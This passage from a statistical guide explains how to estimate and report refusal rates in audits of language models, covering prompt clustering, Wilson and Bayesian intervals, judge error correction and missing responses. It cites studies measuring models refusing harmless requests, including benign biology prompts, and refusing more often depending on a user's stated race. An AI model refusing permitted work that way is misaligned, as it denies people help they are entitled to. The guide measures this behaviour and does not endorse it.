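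Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because three of the four Anthropic models are successive versions of Opus, and two of those gave almost identical results. The narrower interval is defensible only if the claim is about these 18 models. This is the same choice between a fixed set and a wider population, applied to models instead of prompts.

The odds ratio of 21.03 also depends on the most dangerous third of the prompts, which Anthropic's models refused every time. Without those prompts, it falls to 12.91, with intervals of 8.59 to 19.42 by prompt and 3.43 to 48.64 by model.

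Weidener and colleagues report an intraclass correlation for prompts of only 0.022, but they calculated it over all the models together, so most pairs of sessions of the same prompt came from different models. An auditor who used that figure in the design effect would get 1.09 for five sessions and could be misled into concluding that repetition hardly matters.

Suppose one model always refuses prompts 1 to 5 and never refuses 6 to 10, and a second model does the opposite. If we pool the two models, each prompt has a refusal rate of 50%, so knowing the prompt doesn't help predict a refusal. Within either model, the prompt completely determines whether the model refuses, so ρ is 1. The real models differed less than this, but DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models.

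The 0.022 probably also leaves out differences due to risk level. The differences between the refusal rates at the three levels (20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8%) alone account for about 3.7% of the variance, more than the 2.2% attributed to prompts. To work out how precise one model's refusal rate is, the auditor needs the correlation between sessions of the same prompt within that model.

### Paraphrases and matched sets

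Prompts can also resemble each other. Ten paraphrases of one request are ten prompts, but the model may well treat them all alike. The matched sets of three prompts in RefusalBench raise the same problem. When prompts come in sets, the variance has a third term, for differences between sets, and only adding more sets can reduce it.

Clustering by set instead of by prompt is no harder to calculate, and it automatically accounts for any similarity between the prompts in a set and between the sessions of a prompt. If the sets are equal in size, the auditor averages the results in each set across all its prompts and sessions, then treats those averages as the sample.

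Clustering increases the standard error much more on some tests than on others. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was only 10% larger on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but three times as large on another reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was nearly twice as large on a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Translations are about as close to paraphrases as a standard test gets.

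Some recent studies resample at this higher level. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models decline questions that an image can't answer. Their 900 questions were about 176 images, so their bootstrap resamples images and keeps each image's questions together. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, built from 200 groups of papers. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened their intervals by 11% to 27%. A judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted the two verdicts as one case because counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample size.

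Scores can vary more between languages than they do from the choice of questions or from repeated answers. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four models a question-answering test in several languages and drew five answers to each question. Scores differed between languages by a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Redrawing the test questions moved the score in a given language by about 1 point on average, and repeating the answers moved it by less. In an audit meant to cover many languages, a sixth session per prompt would add very little compared with a sixth language.

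Matched sets help with comparisons within a set. If a model refuses a task for a toxin but answers the same task for a harmless protein, the shared wording can't be the reason. Matching also gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the two refusal rates than unrelated prompts would, but to get that precision the auditor has to compute the difference set by set. Weidener and colleagues instead calculate its uncertainty as if the harmless and dangerous prompts came from separate sets, which loses the added precision.

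Some audits group prompts into two kinds of cluster that cross. Kanke's 1,200 prompts, for example, combine each of 80 claims with each of 15 templates. The template alone could determine whether GPT-5.5 refused, so the sample size for a general conclusion about how the model treats such requests is closer to 15 than to the 1,200 prompts or the 6,000 sessions per model. With only 15 clusters, the clustered standard error is also unreliable. Adding more claims to the same templates would do little about either problem, so new templates would be more useful.

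## Confidence intervals for refusal rates

Auditors usually use the standard error of a refusal rate to report a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the invented audit, the session refusal rate is 45% and the standard error is 7.8 points, so the interval is 29.7% to 60.3%.

The method is good enough for a rate near 50% on 20 prompts, but it fails when the rate is close to 0 or 100% or the sample is very small. Both situations are common in refusal audits, because some models refuse almost nothing and a category may have only a handful of prompts.

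### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. Suppose an auditor repeated the whole audit many times, with new prompts of the same kind and new sessions each time, and computed an interval from each audit. If the method works, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true refusal rate. Statisticians call the percentage that actually contain it the *coverage*.

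A single 95% confidence interval either contains the true refusal rate or doesn't, so strictly speaking there isn't a 95% probability that it does. If a second audit is the same size as the first, its estimate will fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, not 95%, because the second audit has its own sampling error.

The interval also accounts only for random variation. If the judge mislabels polite refusals, or the prompts are unlike anything people ask, every repetition will contain the same error, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

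### Where the textbook interval fails

If the model refuses *x* of *n* independent prompts, the observed rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n* and the textbook interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

Refusal was the most common outcome for three of the four politics prompts in the invented audit. The formula gives 75% plus or minus 42 points, or 33% to 117%. Refusal was not the most common outcome for either of the two routine requests, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% for that category, even though two prompts can't establish that a model never refuses a routine request.

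Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions. They also show that a 95% interval extends past 0 or 100% whenever *p̂* or 1 − *p̂* is above zero but below 1/(1 + *n*/3.84). With 20 prompts, this happens if the model refuses 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 of them.

An auditor could cut off the impossible part of the range, but the interval would still often miss the true rate. Suppose a model refuses 5% of a certain kind of request, and the auditor runs 20 such requests once each. The model refuses none of them in 36% of such audits, which gives an interval of 0% to 0%. Across all possible results, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

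### The Wilson interval

The textbook formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. When the model refuses nothing, the estimated standard error is zero. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a different approach, which is to try out every possible true rate *p* and keep those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p*. The limits are the two solutions of

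(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving this quadratic equation gives

centre = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For three refusals in four prompts, *p̂* is 0.75 and *z*² is 3.84, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. *z*²/*n* is 0.960 and *z*²/2*n* is 0.480.
2. The centre is (0.75 + 0.480)/1.960, or 0.628.
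3. Under the square root, 0.1875/4 is 0.0469 and 3.84/64 is 0.0600. They add up to 0.1069, and the root is 0.327.
4. The half-width is 1.96/1.960 × 0.327, or 0.327.
5. The interval is 0.628 ± 0.327, or 30.1% to 95.4%.

We can check the lower limit by assuming the true rate is 30.1%. The standard error for four prompts would then be 22.9 points, and adding 1.96 times that to 30.1% gives 75%.

The interval is centred on 62.8% rather than the observed 75%. The auditor would get 62.8% by adding 1.92 imaginary refusals and 1.92 imaginary non-refusals to the data. This pull towards 50% keeps the limits between 0 and 100%, and it weakens as the auditor collects more results.

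### Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For three refusals in four tries, the lower limit is 19.4%, the true refusal rate at which three or more refusals would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the model would refuse all four times 97.5% of the time, so *p*⁴ = 0.975 and the upper limit is 99.4%.

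If the results are independent, this method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Its intervals are wider than they need to be, because their coverage is usually well above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, which is approximate but has coverage closer to 95% on average.

A *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the auditor considers plausible before seeing any data. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *x* refusals in *n* prompts, the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For three refusals in four prompts, it runs from 28.4% to 94.7%. An auditor who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Most people interpret an ordinary confidence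 interval the same way, but that interpretation is incorrect.

The auditor has to state the prior because it strongly affects the interval when there is little data. For example, an auditor who expected a refusal rate of around 10% might choose a Beta(2, 18) prior. Three refusals in four trials would then give an interval of 7% to 39%, which excludes the observed rate of 75%. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout so that the benchmark results determine the intervals, and that seems the right default for a published audit.

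The table compares the four methods. The last column gives the coverage for 20 prompts when the true rate is 5%.

| Method | 3 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 33% to 117% | 28.1% to 71.9% | 0% to 0% | 64% |
| Wilson | 30.1% to 95.4% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 0% to 16.1% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 19.4% to 99.4% | 27.2% to 72.8% | 0% to 16.8% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 28.4% to 94.7% | 29.8% to 70.2% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 92% |

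None of the methods has exactly 95% coverage. Twenty prompts allow only 21 possible results, so coverage jumps as the true refusal rate changes, and at a true rate of 5% the Wilson interval's coverage happens to be a little below 95%. For ten refusals in 20 prompts, all four methods give nearly the same interval.

### When the model refuses nothing

If a model refuses none of *n* prompts, its true refusal rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*.

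The exact version takes one line. A model with refusal rate *p* gets through *n* independent prompts without a refusal with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the top. A Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/*n*.

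| Prompts, none refused | Rule of three | Exact one-sided limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 27.8% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The rule is useless for the two routine requests in the invented audit. The exact limit shows that a model that refuses three quarters of such requests could still have refused neither, so a report should not give their refusal rate as 0% without comment. The Wilson limit is also too low with only two prompts, so the exact formula is safer.

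The same reasoning works for a model that refuses every prompt, with a lower limit of 0.05^(1/*n*). Weidener and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the 15 should-refuse prompts in RefusalBench. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this mark on prompts of that kind, an auditor would need 59 independent prompts and a refusal on every one, or 73 with the two-sided Wilson interval.

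### The case against the textbook interval

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using textbook confidence intervals for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Under the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in their paper's title), the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The figure of 1.96 comes from that curve, so it is reliable only if there are enough observations.

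They tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), 80,000 in total. They then computed every kind of interval for each data set and counted how often it contained the true rate.

The textbook interval's coverage was below target at all four sample sizes. Even with 100 results, its 95% version covered the true value 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77% with ten results and 50% with three. The bootstrap's coverage was also well below target on small samples. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to the target at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

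The shortfall at 100 results is modest when averaged over all true refusal rates, but most of it comes from rates near 0% and 100%. An audit of a model that rarely refuses will therefore have a larger shortfall than the average.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate. They deliberately give no sample size above which the textbook method is safe, because the threshold depends on the data. They argue that the recommended methods are just as easy to run and work as well on large samples, so there is little reason to risk using the textbook method.

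Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions from separate simulations, some using samples from real test results. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate with 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not give an interval for any of the four categories in the invented audit.

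The two papers disagree about how to calculate an interval for the difference between two models on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster. The disagreement doesn't affect the advice about single rates.

### Clustered data and a reply

An audit with repeated sessions doesn't produce independent results, so the simulations described so far don't apply to its session refusal rate. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second set of simulations for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and the sessions of a prompt form the same kind of group.

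In these simulations, each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals did badly because they assume every answer is independent. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, account for the grouping, but their coverage was still too low on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the target coverage at every sample size.

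Applied to refusals, that model assumes each prompt's *p* comes from a beta distribution. Its mean is the overall refusal rate, and a second parameter controls how much prompts differ. The software draws 10,000 pairs of parameter values from the prior, then weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of the mean. For the invented audit, it is about 30% to 60%, almost the same as the textbook interval computed from a clustered standard error.

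There is a good case for clustered standard errors in larger tests. Miller justifies the method for tests with a large number of questions, while the simulations stop at 100 results, and in the grouped case those results come from fewer independent groups. Bowyer and colleagues themselves accept textbook methods for tests with thousands of examples. A clustered standard error should cause few problems in an audit with several hundred unrelated prompts and a refusal rate of 30%.

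The Bayesian model also had an advantage in the comparison, because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on overall rates from a different distribution, and it still did well. But they kept the same assumption about how much groups vary, so the tests don't show how it would perform if prompts differed in some other way.

The clustered standard error doesn't work on its own for small audits or extreme rates. If every session ends in refusal, both it and the textbook standard error are zero. With 20 prompts and a moderate refusal rate, a small correction is enough. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the *t*-distribution value for 20 clusters, widens the invented audit's interval to 28.7% to 61.3%.

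### Which interval belongs to which rate

The right confidence interval depends on the refusal rate and on whether the claim is about only the prompts tested or requests of that kind in general. The table lists the choices for the invented audit.

| Rate | Estimate | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-session modal refusal rate, requests of this kind | 50% | Wilson, *n* = 20 prompts | 29.9% to 70.1% |
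| Session refusal rate, requests of this kind | 45% | Clustered by prompt, *t* distribution | 28.7% to 61.3% |
| Session refusal rate, these 20 prompts only | 45% | Within-prompt variance only | 37.0% to 53.0% |
| Refusal probability of one prompt refused three times in five | 60% | Wilson, *n* = 5 sessions | 23.1% to 88.2% |

The modal refusal rate has one yes-or-no verdict per prompt, so the Wilson formula applies, with the number of prompts as *n*, when the prompts are unrelated and the verdicts are therefore independent. If the prompts come in matched sets or share templates, the auditor needs a clustered method here too.

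This interval estimates the modal rate the auditor would expect from many more prompts of the same kind with five sessions each. It doesn't estimate the session refusal rate, or the share of prompts that the model refuses more often than not in the long run. If a model refuses every prompt 30% of the time, an audit of 1,000 prompts would give a Wilson interval of about 14% to 19%. That interval excludes both the session refusal rate of 30% and the long-run modal rate of zero, and adding prompts would only narrow it around 16%.

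Putting all 100 sessions into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 35.6% to 54.8% for the session refusal rate, which is much too narrow. Given the correct standard error of 7.8 points, an interval of that width would contain the true rate only about 78% of the time. Chandrahas warns that both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent scores and recommends the cluster bootstrap for repeated answers. With only 20 prompts, that bootstrap has the weakness Arawjo found in bootstraps generally, so its interval is probably slightly too narrow.

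One alternative is the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, about 42 for the invented audit. It gives an interval of 31% to 60% and keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. *evalstats* includes a version of Wilson adapted for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating it to later work.

None of these adjustments works when all the sessions have the same outcome. In that case it is safer to use the number of prompts as *n* in the Wilson or exact formula.

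*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (*benchmark accuracy*) from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions (*generalized accuracy*). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population.

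NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, the kind of regression the Oversight Board used. These regressions use all the results together to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Using simulations and results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that they could give correct estimates of generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than simpler methods. To do this, they make extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties vary.

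A mixed model also shows whether a rate comes from steady or erratic behaviour. In NIST's data, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task with questions about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did better on some questions than on others. On the task that asks whether an argument is logically valid, their results varied less between questions, but they answered the same question less consistently. In a refusal audit, the same analysis can distinguish a model that consistently refuses certain prompts from one that refuses at random.

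HiBayES, a free package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian models. These are most useful when many AI models have been tested on the same prompts. With one AI model and 20 prompts, the auditor has too little data to check the assumptions, and a clustered confidence interval is easier to defend.

### What five sessions show about one prompt

For a claim about a single prompt, the sessions are the sample. If they are independent, the auditor can apply the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson formula to them directly, but the resulting intervals are very wide.

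| Refusals out of five | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 4% to 62% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 12% to 77% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

A prompt refused in three of five sessions could have a refusal probability anywhere from one quarter to seven eighths. Under the Wilson interval, only a unanimous result in five sessions rules out a refusal probability of one half. The invented audit therefore shows what the model usually does for only eight of its 20 prompts, and for none of them under the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval.

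Weidener and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for each prompt and model by bootstrapping the five sessions, with 10,000 resamples. If the model refused all five times, every resample contains only refusals, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with an 80% chance of refusing a prompt would refuse it in all five sessions about a third of the time. More resamples would not widen the interval, because they all reuse the same five outcomes.

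More sessions narrow the confidence interval, but slowly. To estimate a refusal probability near 50% to within ten percentage points, an auditor needs more than 90 sessions of the same prompt. That is practical for a few prompts of special interest, but rarely for a whole test set.

A hierarchical model can improve the estimate for each prompt without more sessions, by also using the results from the other prompts. With the variance estimates from the invented audit, it would put the refusal probability at about 85% instead of 100% for a prompt refused in all five sessions, and at about 12% instead of zero for one refused in none. These estimates are more accurate on average if the prompts are similar. If a prompt is unlike the rest, such as a harmless request among hazardous ones, the model pulls its estimate towards theirs, and only more sessions of that prompt can correct the error.

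## Labelling errors and missing responses

The intervals in the previous section are calculated as if every label were correct and no responses were missing. Wrong labels and missing responses can change the reported refusal rate by much more than the width of the interval.

### How a 2% rate becomes 6.8%

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its *specificity* is the share of non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. Suppose both are 95%, and an auditor runs 10,000 unrelated prompts once each on a model that refuses 200 of them, or 2%. The judge finds 190 of the 200 refusals but also labels 490 of the 9,800 non-refusals as refusals. Almost three quarters of the 680 reported refusals are therefore false alarms, and the audit reports a refusal rate of 6.8%, with a Wilson interval of 6.3% to 7.3%.

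With a true rate of 45%, the same judge would give a measured rate of 45.5%, because the missed refusals and false alarms nearly cancel out. The error is largest when a model refuses almost nothing or almost everything. The judge is 95% accurate in every case, so accuracy alone doesn't show how far off the measured rate is. In the 2% example, a judge that never labelled anything a refusal would be 98% accurate.

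### Correcting for the judge

If the auditor knows how often the judge is wrong in each direction, the error can be undone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from how the observed rate arises:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

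In the example, this is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.018/0.90, which is 2%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate both accuracies from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that people have labelled. Suppose it contains 100 refusals and 100 non-refusals, and the judge gets 95 of each right. The Wilson interval for the specificity runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. At 97.8%, the corrected refusal rate would be 5.0%. At 93.2%, it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every reported refusal. (Below that the formula gives a negative rate, which the auditor should read as zero.)

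An interval that treats the judge's accuracy as known is too narrow. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.3 percentage points if the auditor counts only the sampling of prompts, and 2.4 points if the auditor also counts uncertainty about the judge. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so when refusals are rare, most of the hand-checking should go into non-refusals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the hand-checking between refusals and non-refusals to shorten that interval.

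The correction also magnifies errors when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and any error in the observed rate grows fivefold. If they add up to 100%, the judge does no better than chance, and the formula can't be used because the denominator is zero.

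*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a practical way to compute the interval. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. They then ran a cluster bootstrap with 10,000 rounds. In each round, they resampled whole papers, drew a sensitivity and specificity at random from the range consistent with those counts, and applied the correction. A refusal auditor can do the same by resampling prompts instead of papers.

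For the invented audit, with the judge and calibration set described above, the corrected rate would be 44.4% instead of 45%. The standard error would rise from 7.8 to 8.8 points, mostly because the correction divides by 0.9. The judge's labelling errors are a minor problem when the audit has only 20 prompts.

Another approach is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines the two kinds of label:

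corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The auditor chooses λ to keep the variance small, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. In the 2% example, 200 randomly chosen human labels alone would give a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, and adding the judge with the best λ would reduce it only to about 0.9. For a rate this low, a judge that is right 95% of the time adds very little to a modest amount of human labelling.

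*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. The paper argues that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. For refusals, the auditor can divide the rule-of-three limit by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge reports no refusals in 300 prompts, the upper limit on the refusal rate is 1% with perfect sensitivity and 5% with a sensitivity of 20%, provided that the 20% is well established.

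### When a vote across sessions helps

Suppose the model never refuses a certain prompt and the judge has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each session. Only about 0.1% of such prompts will then have at least three false alarms in five sessions. If the model always refuses 2% of prompts and never refuses the rest, the judge in the example would give a session refusal rate of 6.8% but a five-session modal refusal rate of 2.1%, which is much closer to the true 2%.

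Taking the most common label across sessions corrects errors only if they are independent. If the judge misreads every response to 5% of the prompts, perhaps because the subject leads the model to open with a warning, all five labels for those prompts are wrong and the modal rate is also 6.8%. Voting can even make errors more frequent when they recur in most sessions but not all. If a prompt produces a false alarm 60% of the time, a vote over five sessions gets it wrong 68% of the time.

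Voting across sessions removes real refusals as well as false ones. If the model refuses every prompt 2% of the time, the modal refusal rate with the same judge would be about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the rate at which users are refused. To reduce only the judge's randomness, an auditor can have the judge label each response several times and use the majority label for that session.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model read each response twice and counted a refusal if either reading was "yes", rather than requiring a majority. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of error, this rule would lower missed refusals to 0.25% but raise false alarms to 9.75%. The rule suited their purpose of removing refusals before measuring bias in edited social media posts, but it would be a poor way to measure a refusal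 rate.

Their results also show that a good judge can have a false alarm rate far below 5%. The reported refusal rate was below 1% for most of the nine models and only 0.09% for Qwen3 32B on one of the two tasks. The reported refusal rate includes false alarms, so the false alarm rate can't have been much higher.

### The keyword audit

Some audits detect refusals with a list of words instead of a model judge. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined such a rule from their earlier experiments, which tested eight open models that read images and text, with various safety instructions added to the prompt. The rule counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase typical of refusals or a single word such as "harmful", "unsafe" or "unethical".

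The instructions used the words on the list. One told the model to reason step by step about whether the request was harmful, illegal or unethical, so a model could use these words to say that a question was none of these things, and then answer it.

The rule flagged 7,532 of 28,000 responses to harmless requests, or 27%. The researchers then had a Claude Haiku model label nearly all of the flagged responses and about a tenth of the others. They estimated about 138 refusals in all, roughly one for every 55 flags, and a pooled refusal rate of 0.52%. The rule also missed refusals, since 27 of the 31 direct refusals that the researchers identified separately contained none of the listed words.

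Of the 7,376 flagged responses that the judge called answers, 90% came from setups with the step-by-step instruction, so the false-alarm rate depended on the instruction being tested. A comparison between instructions would mostly have measured how often each one made the model repeat the listed words. One overall correction for specificity wouldn't have fixed this, because the correction formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across everything it is applied to. An auditor who compares models or setups should therefore check the judge separately on each.

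The estimate of 0.52% is itself quite uncertain. For single combinations of a model and a setup, the upper limits reach 10.92%. Limits of this size are expected because the judge read an average of 36 unflagged responses per combination, and finding no refusals in 36 responses gives a Wilson upper limit of 9.6%. These limits account only for sampling error, not for errors by the judge.

Labelling errors could matter. The researchers compared repeated judgements of 580 responses and found 95.3% agreement overall, but only 18.2% agreement on the refusal label. These figures are consistent with three responses being labelled a refusal both times, 27 only once, and 550 neither time. Overall agreement is high because of those 550 non-refusals.

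Nutfullin and colleagues argue that the keyword count could be right only if the judge had missed the overwhelming majority of refusals, and that the repeated labels give no sign of this. Repeated labels are weak evidence here, since a judge that always misses the same refusals would still give consistent labels. Better evidence for the low estimate is that 96% of the false flags in the step-by-step setups matched the fixed wording of the instruction. The mass refusals were clearly an artefact, but the data can't distinguish a true rate of 0.5% from one of, say, 1%.

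Their archive also contains a possible case of an error that majority voting would not correct. One setup ran each request on five noisy copies of the image and took the majority label, and the keyword rule counted an empty response as safe. In other runs with the same prompt format, three of the models returned nothing. Five empty responses would have produced a unanimous "safe" label, and the surviving records don't show how often this happened.

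### What counts as a refusal

Even a perfect judge needs a definition. On RefusalBench, the overall rate across 19 models depends on which labels Weidener and colleagues count.

| Labels counted as refusal | Rate |
|---|---|
| Direct and indirect refusals (headline figure in the results) | 30.2% |
| Direct refusals and non-responsive answers (headline definition in the methods) | 30.4% |
| Direct, indirect and non-responsive | 31.5% |
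| All of these and partial help | 47.3% |

The first three definitions give nearly the same overall rate, but counting partial help as refusal raises it a lot, especially for harmless requests. The refusal rate for human proteins with no security concern rises from 20% to about 38%. The ranking of the models hardly changes, with a correlation of 0.997 between the strict and the broad definitions. Either definition can therefore show which model refuses most, but a claim that models refuse "nearly half" of biology requests would hold only under the broad one.

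Clarification questions are harder to label. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asked for a one-sentence response. They varied the user's apparent identity by stating a race or nationality or by writing the instruction in a dialect. They counted 1,743 of 13,206 responses (13.2%) as refusals. The model openly declined in only 38 of these (0.3% of all responses). In the rest, it avoided the task, typically by asking for the full prompt.

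Asking for the rest of a sentence fragment seems reasonable, and most readers wouldn't call it a refusal. Haq and Saldías reply that the user still didn't get the sentence, and that a real need for more information wouldn't depend on who was asking. With otherwise identical wording, the model failed to complete the task for 28.9% of prompts when the user said he was Black and 20.7% when he said he was White. This is good evidence of unequal treatment. But counting only open refusals reverses the order, with seven for the Black user and 15 for the White user, although those numbers are too small to mean much. It would be clearer to report the two outcomes separately and call the larger one a failure to complete the task.

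They also checked their keyword rule by hand on 504 responses and found no false alarms and a sensitivity of 98.5%. That sensitivity is probably too high, because they deliberately over-sampled flagged responses. One reviewer found two missed refusals and the other found three among 336 unflagged responses, half of which came from Gemma. If all the missed refusals were Gemma's, its full set of unflagged responses would contain about 170 more missed refusals, and the sensitivity would be closer to 91%. An auditor who checks a sample like this has to weight it to match the proportions in the whole audit.

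### Blocked, cut-off and failed requests

The denominator of a refusal rate can also be wrong. The provider's filter may block a request, a response may stop at the length limit, or a technical failure may occur, and the auditor needs to decide in advance how to count each case.

Weidener and colleagues record filter blocks as direct refusals without sending them to the judges. An audit can miss these blocks if its software treats them as technical errors. In the earlier example, a model refuses 30% of requests and a filter blocks another 14%. If the software discards the blocks, or retries each blocked request until a response arrives, the audit will report a refusal rate of 35% (30/86) instead of 44%.

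Cut-off responses shouldn't be counted as refusals, since the model may have been about to answer. RefusalBench labels them "non-responsive", so they count as refusals under the definition in its methods section but not under the one in its results section. An auditor should rerun the prompts with a higher length limit and report any responses that are still cut off as a separate category.

Technical failures leave no response to label. RefusalBench lost six of 13,395 requests to timeouts. The Oversight Board lost 476 of 14,000, or 3.4%, even after retrying with longer and longer waits. It excluded these requests because the error codes pointed to network and capacity problems, and it found nothing significant in their number or distribution.

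A reader can check how much missing responses could matter by counting them all as refusals and then all as answers. The Board's published rates for each kind of request imply that models refused roughly 6,900, or about 51%, of the 13,524 requests that got a response. Counting the missing 476 as refusals gives 52.7% of 14,000, and counting them as answers gives 49.3%. The gap between the two percentages always equals the share of requests with missing responses. This range reflects only the missing data, so it comes on top of the confidence interval.

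The Board's main finding is that models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. If 3.4% of requests failed in each group, the true rates would be between 13.5% and 16.9% for permissive jurisdictions and between 32.8% and 36.2% for restrictive ones, a difference of at least about 16 points. The difference could disappear only if nearly all 476 failures were among the 2,000 flyer and poem requests about permissive jurisdictions and all of them would have been refusals, which would raise that group's rate to 34.5%. This is very unlikely given what the Board reports about the errors, and a count of failures by group would rule it out.

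Missing sessions can widen the limits on a modal refusal rate much more than those on a session refusal rate. If one refusal were missing from each of the six prompts with three refusals in the invented audit, the two limits would be 39% and 45% for the session refusal rate, and 20% and 50% for the modal refusal rate.

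## Reporting refusal rates by category

Most audits report refusal rates by subject or level of risk as well as overall, because a model that refuses half the prompts may refuse every question about viruses and none about politics. Each category's rate depends only on the prompts in that category, so a sample large enough for the overall rate can be too small for the category rates. The table shows this effect in the invented audit.

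| Category | Prompts | Modal refusal rate | 95% interval | Session refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
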